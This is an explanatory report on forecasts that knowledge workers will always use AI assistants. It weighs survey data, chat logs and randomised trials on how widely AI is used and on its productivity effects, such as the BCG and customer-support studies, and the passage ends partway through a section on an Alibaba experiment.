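# Will knowledge workers always work alongside an AI assistant? The forecast and the evidence on how AI changes white-collar work

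## What the forecast says and the terms needed to judge it

Knowledge workers, also called white-collar workers, are people whose jobs mainly involve handling information, such as accountants, lawyers, programmers, analysts and office clerks. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, they have had access to software that drafts text, summarises documents and writes computer code in response to plain-language requests. Many people in technology and business now expect knowledge workers to use an AI assistant in their jobs from now on. An assistant here is an AI system that responds to a person's requests while the person does the task and decides what to keep.

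The "always" in the forecast usually goes undefined. It can mean "whenever they work", as an accountant always has a spreadsheet open, or "for good", so that AI will never do the work without the accountant. Evidence for the first meaning is only weak evidence for the second, since a company could have every analyst using an assistant all day in 2026 and employ no analysts in 2040. The forecast also doesn't specify how many workers it covers or whether the person or the software is in charge. These are four separate claims, and each needs its own test.

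Reach is the claim that nearly all knowledge workers use an AI assistant. It would be false if a large group still did not use one years after employers had bought the tools, whether by choice or because their work gave them no reason to. Licence counts are not enough to test the claim, because people hold licences for programs they never open.

Constancy means that workers use the assistant through most of the working day. A lawyer who asks a chatbot one question a week counts fully towards reach but adds almost nothing to constancy. Usage logs or time diaries would be evidence against constancy if they showed that typical users turn to the assistant for a few tasks and then close it, and that their use doesn't grow as the tools improve.

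Present data can weaken the claim of permanence, that the arrangement will last, but cannot establish it. The clearest evidence against it would be tasks that people and AI first did together and AI later did alone, or employers that stopped hiring for a role after a period of assisted work. Permanence would also fail if workers stopped using the tools.

Direction is the claim that the person sets the goal and judges the result while the software helps. Evidence against it would include workplaces where software assigns tasks and evaluates workers, and jobs made up of whatever tasks the software can't do.

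### Who has made the forecast, and when

The idea is much older than today's chatbots. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) expected people and computers to work in a close partnership. His reason came from logging his own working hours in 1957, when he found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate. He expected computers to take over this routine work. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, "at least in the early years".

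Licklider did not expect the partnership to be permanent. He thought machines might well outdo the brain in most of its functions eventually, and he conceded dominance to them in the distant future. Before then he expected "a fairly long interim" of joint work. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone until 1980, which by his count left five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". He also described a failure of direction in some large control systems of the 1950s, where the operators were there "more to help than to be helped" and mainly did what engineers had found infeasible to automate.

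The forecast came back in 2023, often from people with a commercial interest in it. In March, Microsoft (2023) announced Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Excel and its other office programs. It promised that Copilot "works alongside you" and that "You decide what to keep, modify or discard", which states the direction claim plainly. In June, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a 7,000-word essay, reported at the time by Fortune (2023), that contains perhaps the broadest version of the forecast. Andreessen wrote that every person will have an AI assistant and that it "will be present through all of life's opportunities and challenges", a passage that the blog post *Marc Andreessen's vision of the digital daemon* (2024) reproduces. Bill Gates, Microsoft's cofounder, was more careful that November. He wrote that everybody with an internet connection would soon be able to get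 a personal assistant that runs on AI, according to a later report by Fortune (2023). This is a claim about access, and a person with access to an assistant may still not use it.

In 2023, analysts at Gartner, a research and advisory company, estimated that half of employees would have a "robo-assistant" by 2028. *AI Probably Won't Take Your Job In 2024* (Catacora, 2023) reported the estimate from a Gartner webinar but did not define "robo-assistant", so two people could judge the estimate differently in 2028. The estimate covers only how many employees would have an assistant, and half is far fewer than nearly all. The same webinar gave a reason to be cautious about adoption forecasts in general. Gartner analyst Whit Andrews recalled that in 2019, 81 per cent of chief information officers told the company they would have AI by 2023, but only 32 per cent did.

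Some well-known statements that resemble the forecast are advice. For example, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote at the end of 2025 of a concept in which "we always think of AI as a scaffolding for human potential vs a substitute" (quoted in Reece, 2026). This is a view of how people should treat AI, so no employment figure could refute it.

From 2025, forecasters began to shift their attention from assistants to agents, AI systems that receive a goal and carry out many steps by themselves before a person looks at the result. Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) described three phases. AI first acts as an assistant. Agents then join teams as "digital colleagues" and take on specific tasks at a person's direction. Finally, agents run whole business processes while people set the direction, "checking in as needed". Microsoft acknowledged that many organisations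 would be in all three phases at once, but it presented the assistant as the starting point. According to Angelo (2026), in *Jensen Huang just painted the most bold image of AI's future*, the head of the chip maker Nvidia imagined his company in 2036 with 75,000 people and 7.5 million agents, a hundred for each person. IBM's chief scientist, Ruchir Puri, told Brodsky in *What AI means for the future of work* that the coming work would be like "a job of a manager".

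Gartner's own revision is the most striking because it concerns the same year as its earlier estimate. Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2028 over half of enterprises will stop paying for assistive AI, such as copilots, and favour platforms that commit to results. It also predicted that employees will become stewards who supervise outcomes "rather than performing tasks". The two predictions can both come true, since one is about employees and the other is about what companies buy, and a company may get an assistant free with another product. Still, Gartner expected in 2023 that the assistant would spread by 2028, and it now expects most companies to have moved on to something else by then.

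Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known opposing forecast. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent (*Behind the Curtain*, 2025). His position has since shifted. In January 2026 he wrote that AI is a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he described a milder prospect, in which AI does 90 per cent of a job and people expand the rest (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). By June he was again arguing that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology.

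In July 2026, Amodei's head of economics, Peter McCrory, found no material rise in American unemployment from AI. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares his position with Amodei's. The unemployment rate was 4.2 per cent in June, and workers in jobs where people use Claude to automate many tasks had fared no worse than others. McCrory did see weaker hiring of young workers in those jobs. The unemployment findings are evidence against the fast end of Amodei's range, but the range runs to May 2030, so his forecast could still prove right. Even if half of entry-level jobs went, everyone in the remaining jobs might still have an assistant open all day. The forecast therefore contradicts permanence for entry-level workers, but not reach or constancy for other workers.

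There may not be a single answer for all white-collar work. Gartner (2025) described four outcomes, which depend on whether people want AI to do the work or want to do it with AI, and on whether the work changes. In the first, many busy workers use AI to do the same work better. In the second, fewer staff at a customer-service desk handle what AI could not. In the third, a business has few workers or none, and in the fourth, people and AI take on problems that neither could have tackled before. Gartner told executives to prepare for all four. That is sensible advice for a manager, but a prediction that allows for all four outcomes would be hard to prove wrong.

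### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Amodei and McCrory disagree mostly about how the tasks in a job fit together. Economists who study technology at work usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks, where a task is a unit of work with its own output. An office clerk, for example, answers emails, books meetings, enters invoices and calms a supplier whose payment is late. Technology takes over individual tasks, and employers then decide what to do with the job that remains. They may give the clerk more of the same tasks, add new ones, or employ fewer clerks. McCrory noted that no job in O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations by task, has all of its tasks handled by Claude.

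That finding offers less reassurance about employment than it may appear to. If AI takes over a share *s* of the time a job requires, and the AI's part takes none of the worker's time, each worker can produce 1/(1 − *s*) times as much as before. With *s* at 0.9, the figure in Amodei's May 2026 remark, output per worker rises tenfold. The job survives because a tenth of it still needs a person, but the employer needs the same number of people only if customers want ten times as much of the product. On this point, Amodei appealed to the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. By this reasoning, cheaper legal advice would attract enough new clients to keep lawyers busy. He added in the same conversation that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, and Lichtenberg pointed out that new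 demand and retraining take time.

The tenfold gain also assumes that the AI's part takes no time. If checking the AI's output takes a tenth of the original time, the worker spends a fifth of the original time on each unit, and the gain falls to fivefold. Checking is an example of a new task, meaning work that exists only because people use AI.

### Automation and augmentation

Nearly every argument about AI and jobs uses the words "automation" and "augmentation." Automation means AI does a task a person used to do. Augmentation means AI makes a person more productive, or able to do more, while the person remains involved in the work. Writers often treat them as rival kinds of technology, with augmentation good for workers and automation bad.

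When an AI drafts a clerk's emails, it automates a task the clerk used to do. It also augments the clerk, who still corrects and sends the drafts but gets through the inbox faster. Both terms apply because they describe the effect on different things, the task and the worker. If three clerks with the software now handle what four handled before, and the fourth has gone, a manager looking at the whole office might say that the software has automated one clerk's worth of work by augmenting the other three.

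Whether AI use counts as augmentation or automation depends on whether the description is of a job or a task, so a statistic about "augmentation" means little until its unit is clear. In May 2025 Axios reported Anthropic's finding that people used AI mainly for augmentation, which the article explained as helping people do a job. In the same passage, Amodei predicted a shift towards automation within a couple of years or less. The finding is not necessarily good news for employment, because help with a job may consist entirely of automated tasks, and the figure does not measure how many people employers will want next year.

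### Assistant and agent, exposure and use

An assistant and an agent may run on the same model, but they differ in how much the system does before a person checks its work. A clerk might ask an assistant for a reply to one supplier, then read it and send it, or tell an agent to settle the routine supplier queries and read a report at the end of the day. Gartner distinguished the two by whether the system may trigger actions in a company's other systems within set limits. People use the terms loosely outside technical writing. In 2023, Gates called the personal assistants he described "agents" because they would make suggestions before anyone asked.

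The distinction determines what would make the forecast correct. A clerk who supervises ten agents works with AI all day and is in charge of it, so constancy and direction could both hold. But the clerk no longer does the tasks, so the original forecast, in which a person writes and an assistant helps, would be wrong.

Exposure is a prediction of how far AI could help with the tasks of an occupation, while use is what people do with it. The investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated in March 2023 that AI could automate a quarter of American work, including 46 per cent of office and administrative support, 44 per cent of legal work and 6 per cent of construction (Captain, 2023, *How AI Will Change the Workplace*). Goldman Sachs made these estimates of exposure four months after ChatGPT came out, but people cite such numbers as if they measured use.

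A Danish study shows that data on exposure to AI can mislead when used in place of data on its use. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, lawyers, software developers and office clerks, and linked their answers to official records of pay and employment. Early-career employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark, as it had in the United States. A researcher with only exposure data might well have blamed AI. But Humlum and Vestergaard also knew which workplaces encouraged chatbot use, and the decline was no steeper there. AI could still have reduced hiring in other ways, since a firm might hire less because it expects AI to do the work later, or because it has lost customers to a rival that uses AI. However, the result makes the simplest explanation, that firms adopt chatbots and then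 stop hiring juniors, hard to sustain for Denmark up to the end of 2024.

### How researchers measure the effects

Workers who use AI differ from those who do not. They may be younger, keener or already more productive, so a plain comparison of the two groups mixes the effect of the tool with the effect of who chose it. A randomised trial avoids this problem by letting chance decide who is offered the tool. Researchers take, say, 1,000 clerks, offer the assistant to 500 picked at random by a computer, and leave the other 500 as they were. The two groups should then be alike on average in everything else, including things that nobody measured. Any later difference between them, beyond what luck would produce, is the effect of the offer. Trials give more certainty about cause, but their results are often narrower, because they cover only the firms that agreed to take part, the tasks the researchers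 chose and the weeks or months that the trial ran.

Not everyone who gets an offer takes it up, and so trials yield two different numbers. The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect of being offered the tool, counting those who never used it. The effect on users is the estimated effect on those whom the offer led to use it. Suppose that 60 per cent of the clerks with the offer use the assistant, that 10 per cent of the others get hold of a similar tool anyway, and that the group with the offer spends on average 10 minutes a day less on email. The intention-to-treat effect is 10 minutes. The offer changed the behaviour of only 50 per cent of the clerks, so researchers divide:

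effect on users = intention-to-treat effect ÷ (share using with the offer − share using without it) = 10 ÷ (0.6 − 0.1) = 20 minutes.

The division is valid only if the offer changes email time solely through use of the tool. The result also applies only to clerks who used the tool because of the offer, and it may be wrong for people who would have found one anyway or who refused one. The 10-minute figure is more useful to a company deciding whether to buy licences for everybody, and the 20-minute figure to a clerk deciding whether to start using the tool.

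Where nobody has run a trial, economists often use a difference-in-differences comparison. They measure how an outcome such as pay changes among adopters and non-adopters from before the technology arrived until some time after, then subtract the non-adopters' change from the adopters'. If adopters' monthly pay rose by 2,000 kroner and that of comparable non-adopters by 1,900, the estimate is 100 kroner. The subtraction removes any fixed gap between the groups and any change, such as inflation, that affects both equally, but it doesn't remove a difference in trend. If ambitious people adopt chatbots and were already heading for larger raises, the estimate will wrongly include the extra pay they would have received anyway. Researchers therefore check whether the two groups moved in parallel in the years before the technology arrived. If they did, it is more believable, though not proven, that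 they would have continued to do so without it. Humlum and Vestergaard used this design on records for 25,000 workers in 7,000 workplaces and ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 per cent two years after ChatGPT's release.

The date of the tool matters in any study design, and most published trials tested tools from 2020 to 2024. An MIT experiment with ChatGPT on writing tasks was part of the evidence that the Wharton professor Kartik Hosanagar cited to Captain in May 2023, and Humlum and Vestergaard still cited it in March 2026 as proof of large productivity gains. Current tools may save more or less time than these older results suggest. Newer models complete more of a task correctly, which should save more time, but people also give them longer tasks, which are harder to check. Nearly all the tools of those years were assistants, so the trials are most relevant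 to the way of working that Gartner expects companies to stop paying for.

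## How much white-collar work is assisted today

Published figures for the share of workers who use AI at work range from 16 to 87 per cent. The surveys cover different groups of people and measure different things. Five measures are easy to confuse: access, any use, daily use, share of tasks and share of hours.

Helen is an invented management accountant who works 40 hours a week. Her employer pays for an assistant, so she has access. She has used it this year, so she counts under "any use", and she is also a daily user because she asks it to summarise her email every morning. She uses it for two of her ten main tasks, email and the written commentary on the monthly accounts, so her share of tasks is 20 per cent. She spends about 15 minutes a day with it, or 3 per cent of her hours.

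In a poll on daily use, Helen would count the same as a programmer who works with an assistant from nine to five, so we need the last two measures to test whether people work with AI constantly. Even the share of hours is ambiguous. If Helen's two assisted tasks fill ten hours of her week, AI could count as assisting 25 per cent of her working time, although she uses the tool for only an hour and a quarter.

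### Access, any use and daily use

Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 49 per cent of American employees said their organisation had integrated AI. It also reports that 53 per cent used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32 per cent at least a few times a week and 16 per cent daily. More employees used AI than said their organisation had integrated it, so some must be finding tools for themselves. In Henley Business School's *New survey finds AI acceptance on the rise*, 63 per cent of workers sometimes chose not to use available AI tools.

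Gallup's figures cover all employees, including shop and hospital staff, so they understate use in offices. Daily use of AI was 44 per cent in technology, 29 per cent in finance, 24 per cent in professional services, and between 8 and 17 per cent in the other seven industries. Daily use is far from universal even in technology, though the rate among white-collar staff there is probably somewhat above 44 per cent, because the figure also includes workers such as cleaners.

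AI use at work is growing quickly, though. A year earlier, Gallup had found that 45 per cent of employees used AI at all and 10 per cent used it daily (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*). Daily users have since risen from about 22 to 30 per cent of all AI users, which suggests that more people are using AI and that they are using it more often.

Other polls give different levels. SurveyMonkey (2026), with the broadcaster CNBC, found that three in ten workers used AI every day in the third quarter of 2026, about twice Gallup's figure. *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), from SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, found that 41 per cent used AI at all, well below Gallup's figure. The 87 per cent at the top of the range comes from the Work AI Institute's *The Work AI Index* (2026), which covers 6,000 full-time "digital workers" in the United States, Britain and Australia and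 draws on data from the workplace AI company Glean. Gallup's levels seem the safest for the whole workforce because it recruits its panel by random sampling. The Work AI Institute's figure may be closer for people who spend all day at a computer, but it leaves out many of the clerks and receptionists who also count as white-collar workers.

### Which jobs and tasks people use AI for

The most detailed evidence on the share of tasks assisted by AI comes from Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*. They surveyed about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 every three months from August 2025 to May 2026. The respondents came from a commercial online panel, which is not a random sample, so the researchers weighted the answers to match official population and employment statistics.

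O*NET lists 2,040 detailed work activities, too many to ask about in a survey. Bick and colleagues therefore asked workers for their job titles, matched each title to an occupation and showed workers the ten most important activities for their occupation. Workers ticked the ones they did themselves, 4.7 on average. Those who used generative AI for their job then ticked the ones it regularly helped with. An activity's adoption rate is the number of workers who use AI for it divided by the number who do it.

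By May 2026, 45 per cent of workers used generative AI for their job. Bick and colleagues call its use "widespread but shallow". Pooling the four waves, they found that in four out of five occupations more than 20 per cent of workers used it, but that the rate passed 70 per cent in only about one in six. Two tasks in five had an adoption rate above 20 per cent, and none reached 70. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' summary of the work, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), reports that 40 per cent of occupations, but less than 3 per cent of tasks, had an adoption rate of at least 50 per cent.

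Adoption rates are higher for occupations than for tasks because anyone who uses AI for at least one task counts as a user. If an occupation has five tasks and everyone in it uses AI for exactly one, with their choices evenly spread, the occupation's adoption rate is 100 per cent, while each task's is 20 per cent. The pattern is similar among computer programmers, 81 per cent of whom use AI, although no task in the survey has an adoption rate above 61 per cent.

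AI use is highest in computing jobs and among public relations specialists (80 per cent), personal financial advisers and chief executives (both just under 80). The tasks it is most used for are reading documents to gather technical information (61 per cent), preparing research reports and analysing data for trends. Use is low in manual and caring jobs, which the forecast doesn't cover, but also in a good deal of office work. Only 8 per cent of receptionists use AI, and only 8 per cent of people who check documents or materials for accuracy or compliance use it for that task. These low rates are the strongest evidence, at least for now, against the claim that AI assistance will reach all knowledge workers, because these workers are white-collar by any usual definition.

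Similarly, nearly 65 per cent of firms that reported using generative AI for work tasks used it for only one to three types of task, according to US Census Bureau research described by TechInformed.

An adoption rate counts a worker who has AI check one formula the same as a worker who has it produce the whole analysis. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* looks at heavier use. In July 2026 the research group asked 1,106 employed Americans whether AI now did all or nearly all of any task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. One in five said yes for at least one of the ten tasks in the survey. The most common was data analysis, at 7 per cent.

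### Why predictions and chat logs give different answers

Bick and colleagues compared actual AI use with six exposure scores. The best score explained 53 per cent of the variation in use between occupations, and the worst explained less than 1 per cent. Among individual workers, detailed occupation explained only about 18 per cent of the variation in who uses AI, and the two exposure scores tested at this level explained 8 or 9 per cent.

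The errors have a pattern. The table compares actual use with the rate predicted by a widely used score, which is based on judgements of whether a model like GPT-4 could at least double a worker's productivity at each task.

| Occupation | Use AI (%) | Expected from exposure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 8 | 54 |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 17 | 61 |
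| Bank tellers | 18 | 52 |
| Data entry keyers | 27 | 56 |
| Customer service representatives | 30 | 61 |
| Chief executives | 80 | 52 |
| Information security analysts | 85 | 57 |

Goldman Sachs rated office and administrative support as slightly more open to automation than legal work, yet AI use falls furthest short of predictions in clerical jobs. Bick and colleagues suggest that clerks often handle confidential data, follow fixed procedures and gain little by working faster, while executives and analysts can decide for themselves how to work. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Some of the unexpectedly high figures may also be due to chance. Construction equipment operators appear at 61 per cent, and the list includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents, for which sampling error alone could move a figure by 20 points.

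Researchers can also study AI use through AI companies' records. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), for example, sorted conversations with Microsoft's Copilot into work activities according to what the user was trying to do. Anthropic and OpenAI have published similar data. Bick and colleagues found that none of the three datasets matched their survey well. The correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement, were 0.10 for Microsoft, 0.11 for OpenAI and 0.34 for Anthropic. The companies' data also matched one another poorly, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.38.

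Part of the reason is arithmetic:

chats about a task = how common the task is × share of workers who use AI for it × chats needed each time

A log that counts messages overstates AI use for tasks that take more messages. If budgeting and proofreading are equally common and the same share of workers use AI for each, but budgeting takes ten messages and proofreading takes one, the log will show ten times as much budgeting. It also leaves out people who don't use AI, so it can't measure what share of workers do.

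Software that classifies chats from their text alone can also misidentify the work. When a lawyer asks ChatGPT to tidy up a contract, the software is likely to label the task as editing, while O*NET would treat it as drafting legal documents. More than 15 per cent of the OpenAI chats fall under "Edit written materials or documents", an activity that O*NET lists for occupations employing only 2.4 per cent of workers. The ten largest categories account for between 46 and 61 per cent of the chats, compared with 22 per cent of AI use in the survey.

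The survey is also limited, because it covers only each worker's ten main tasks. It is better evidence than the chat logs on who uses AI and for what purpose, though the logs are better evidence on what people type. This matters for employment research because several studies, including one that McCrory co-wrote at Anthropic, use chat logs to decide which occupations AI affects most. Assigning chats to the wrong occupations would tend to make any real differences between occupations look smaller, so there is reason for some caution about McCrory's finding that workers in heavily automated jobs have fared no worse.

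### Whether use spreads from one task to the next

People who do the same task differ greatly in whether they use AI for it. Bick and colleagues found that the task explains 11 per cent of the variation. Adding age, sex, race and education raises this only to 13 per cent, but adding the identity of the worker raises it to 44 per cent. Some people use AI for much more of their work than others. Employers probably account for part of this. Gallup found that employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported AI use were 1.7 times as likely to use it frequently, and Danish workers also use chatbots more where their employers encourage it.

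Bick and colleagues think learning accounts for another part. Someone who has worked out how to use AI for one task has less to learn before trying it on the next. If so, people like Helen will go from two assisted tasks to four or five even if the tools don't improve, and constancy will rise.

In the first of three tests, users who had started at least six months earlier used AI for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in the same occupation. However, early users may just be more enthusiastic.

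The second test tries to remove the effect of keenness. For each worker, Bick and colleagues calculated how often everyone else used AI for the worker's tasks other than the one being studied. Somebody whose other tasks suit AI has a reason to learn it that is unrelated to personality. Such people also used AI more for the task being studied. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of other tasks done with AI raised the chance of using it for this one by 5 to 7 points. In the third test, workers whose jobs led them to use AI at work were also more likely to use it at home.

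The second result is suggestive evidence of learning at best. It holds when the researchers compare workers within broad occupational groups, such as all office and administrative staff. When they compare only people in the same detailed occupation, the estimate drops to about 1 point, with a margin of error several times as large. Bick and colleagues call that version unreliable because tasks vary so little within an occupation. That is fair, but it leaves open the possibility that some occupations attract people who like new tools.

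### Hours

Bick and colleagues found that average weekly hours of use among people who use generative AI at work stayed flat from November 2024 to May 2026. Hours should have risen if use were spreading quickly through each person's day, so this is the most direct evidence so far that use isn't becoming constant. It isn't conclusive, because the number of users grew over the same period. If new users start with an hour a week, they pull the average down even while experienced users are doing more.

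Workers also appear to spend little of their time using AI. Tom's Hardware's *Over 80 percent of companies report no productivity gains from AI* describes a survey of 6,000 executives, in which those who used AI did so for about 90 minutes a week, less than 4 per cent of a 40-hour week. Executives may not be typical, but even if 45 per cent of workers used AI for an average of five hours a week, they would be using it for less than 6 per cent of all working hours. In an occupation where 80 per cent of people used it for ten hours a week, the figure would be 20 per cent.

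### How far to trust what workers report

All these surveys rely on people's own accounts, which can overstate or understate their use of AI. Many workers don't notice AI that is built into other software, such as automatic writing suggestions, so Bick and colleagues treat their adoption rates as a lower bound. Over half of employees have avoided revealing their use of AI, according to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*. They may be right to be wary. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* describes an experiment in which 961 American knowledge workers judged the author of the same piece of writing to be lazier and less principled when they learned that AI had helped.

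Some workers also face pressure to exaggerate their AI use. Howdy.com's *AI Productivity Statistics*, a survey by a recruitment firm, is the source of the often-repeated figure that 16 per cent of professionals sometimes pretend to use AI. The survey covered 1,047 full-time professionals, according to eWeek's *AI at Work*, and 75 per cent of them said they were expected to use AI, while 59 per cent reported using it at least daily. Subtracting the 16 per cent from the 59 per cent would be a mistake, because a person who pretends in front of a manager may use AI on other occasions and may answer an anonymous survey honestly.

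Similar figures about AI skill don't show that people overstate how often they use AI. In a poll of 2,037 American workers for WalkMe, a company that helps businesses get staff to use new software, 28 per cent admitted pretending to know about AI in a meeting, down from 45 per cent in 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit*). GCheck's *Automation Anxiety Report*, based on a survey of 1,500 full-time workers in April 2026, found that 43 per cent believed most of their coworkers were exaggerating their AI skills.

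Claims about benefits are probably less reliable than claims about use. Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, reported that employees lie about how much AI has helped them. People can also overestimate the benefit without lying. Respondents to the Work AI Institute's survey said that AI saved them an average of 11 hours a week, but only 13 per cent reported any improvement in their company's performance. Newport, in *AI Isn't Breaking Work. It's Already Broken*, relays some possible reasons for the gap: workers leave out time spent waiting for agents to finish and switching between tools, and some use AI partly for show. Half of WalkMe's respondents said they had at some point spent longer getting AI to do a task than it would have taken by hand.

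Software records and work logs depend less on workers' memory and pride than surveys do, and researchers have used them in a large trial of Microsoft's Copilot and in a study in Montréal. But an employer's records cover only the employer's tools, so they can miss tools that workers buy themselves. In Howdy.com's survey, 56 per cent of workers said they had paid for more powerful AI tools.

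## How much faster and better people work with an assistant

Someone who reports that AI saves 11 hours a week has to guess how long the same work would have taken without it. Experiments instead compare people who use AI with people who don't. They measure how quickly people do one task, how well they do it, and how much they produce in the whole job, which can change in different directions. A clerk who drafts complaint letters in half the time with AI may make more mistakes in them, and if she writes only two a week, her total output will hardly change.

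Researchers measure speed gains either as time saved per task or as extra tasks completed per hour, and the two percentages aren't interchangeable. Someone who needs 40 per cent less time for a task can do 1/(1 − 0.4) = 1.67 times as many in an hour, so the same result could appear as "40 per cent" in one paper and "67 per cent" in another.

### Short writing tasks

The best-known saving of 40 per cent comes from the MIT experiment that Hosanagar cited in 2023. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang asked 453 professionals with degrees to do short writing tasks typical of their jobs, such as press releases and delicate emails. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT, which was then a few months old. Those with ChatGPT took 40 per cent less time than the others, and the quality of their work was 18 per cent higher, according to *The Human-GenAI Value Loop in Human-Centered Innovation* (2024). *AI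 and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that weaker writers gained most and that participants barely edited ChatGPT's text.

If people barely edited the text, the experiment mostly measured how fast ChatGPT writes, which is closer to testing automation than to testing how a person works with an assistant. The pieces were also self-contained, so nobody needed to know a particular client or the history of a dispute. The experiment showed that large time savings were possible on a task that suits ChatGPT.

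Assistants often save less time on longer professional documents. In a 2024 trial covered by the same review, law students drafted a complaint, a contract, part of an employee handbook and a memo to a client. With GPT-4 they took 22 per cent less time on average, and both strong and weak students worked faster. Quality improved only modestly, mainly among the weaker students.

### Tasks on which quality falls

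An assistant can also make people work faster but worse. The clearest demonstration is a 2023 experiment, published in a journal as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026). The title refers to the uneven boundary of what AI can do. AI may do one task well and another badly, even if both look equally hard to a person.

The participants were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), most of them early in their careers. Just over half developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 small tasks, such as segmenting the market and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 did such tasks well. The others advised a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to miss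 them.

Consultants were randomly assigned to work without AI, with the April 2023 version of GPT-4, or with that version and short training in how to prompt it.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality (1–10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed (%) | 82 | 91 | 93 |
| Brand task: correct answers (%) | 84 | 71 | 60 |
| Brand task: persuasiveness (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
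| Brand task: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |

On the shoe tasks, consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25 per cent faster, finished more tasks and did them better. On the brand task they were also faster, but the share who got the right answer was 19 percentage points lower. Graders who didn't know the right answer found the AI users' recommendations more persuasive, even when they were wrong, so a manager who read only the finished report would have had little indication of a mistake. The consultants who had received training did worst, although the gap between them and the untrained AI users could be due to chance.

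The fall of 19 points comes from a single task that the researchers designed to defeat GPT-4, so it doesn't show how often AI misleads consultants. A current model might well solve that task. The size of the improvement on the shoe tasks also depends on who did the marking. AI users' marks were about 30 to 34 per cent higher when business students graded the work, and 17 to 19 per cent higher when GPT-4 was the grader. When students of product and industrial design rated only the creativity of the shoe ideas, the gap was 12 to 14 per cent. But it was well over 30 per cent when design experts marked all 18 tasks, so the improvement itself seems real.

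The University of Ulm's *GenAI in knowledge work*, a project with a subsidiary of the machinery maker Liebherr, ran from 2024 to July 2025. In its experiment, employees researched information, summarised content and developed new ideas, some with an AI application and a control group without one. AI sped up many of the tasks, but its effect on quality depended on the task. Results also became more alike with AI, which is a drawback if the purpose is to collect different ideas.

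*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports a trial in which the effect of AI differed greatly between tasks. Staff who used AI to extract information from complex documents were 34 per cent faster, and their answers were 17 per cent better. When they used it to analyse data, quality fell by 12 per cent and speed did not change significantly. Yet GPT-4 had helped BCG's consultants with analytical tasks such as segmenting a market, so a label like "analysis" is evidently too broad to predict whether an assistant will help. A manager would need to test the assistant on staff's real documents and questions.

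AI can also improve people's work on tasks it cannot do alone. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave BCG consultants data-science problems outside their skills, chosen so that ChatGPT could explain them well but not solve them unaided. Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 points higher than the control group on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction, on a scale set by the performance of professional data scientists. The results may differ from those of the brand task because faulty code often fails when run, whereas a faulty recommendation can still read well.

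### Customer support, where the assistant covers most of the job

Support agents mostly answer customers, so an assistant that helps with the answers affects nearly their whole working day. This makes customer support the best place to look for effects on total output.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support agents at a software company. The assistant, built on an early GPT model, suggested replies during chats in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The company introduced it to different agents at different times, which allowed a difference-in-differences comparison with agents who were still waiting. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour. (The 14 per cent that appears in many summaries, including MIT Sloan Management Review's *Turbocharging Organizational Learning With GenAI*, comes from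 an earlier draft.)

The gains varied widely by experience. New and less skilled agents became both faster and better, and those with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The rollout was not a randomised trial, and the estimate comes from one company, where agents handle thousands of calls and chats about the same products.

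*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment. For four weeks in early 2024, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba gave an assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 customer-service agents, all with less than a year in the job. The agents handled refunds, exchanges and late deliveries by text chat. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it, and the agent could send, edit or ignore the suggestion.

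On an average day, agents with access to suggestions used one in 29 per cent of their chats, and 18 per cent of them never used one. Access therefore made agents only 7.9 per cent faster at identifying the customer's problem and 1.1 per cent faster at finishing the whole chat. The estimated effects of using a suggestion in every chat were larger, at 27.6 per cent and 4.1 per cent.

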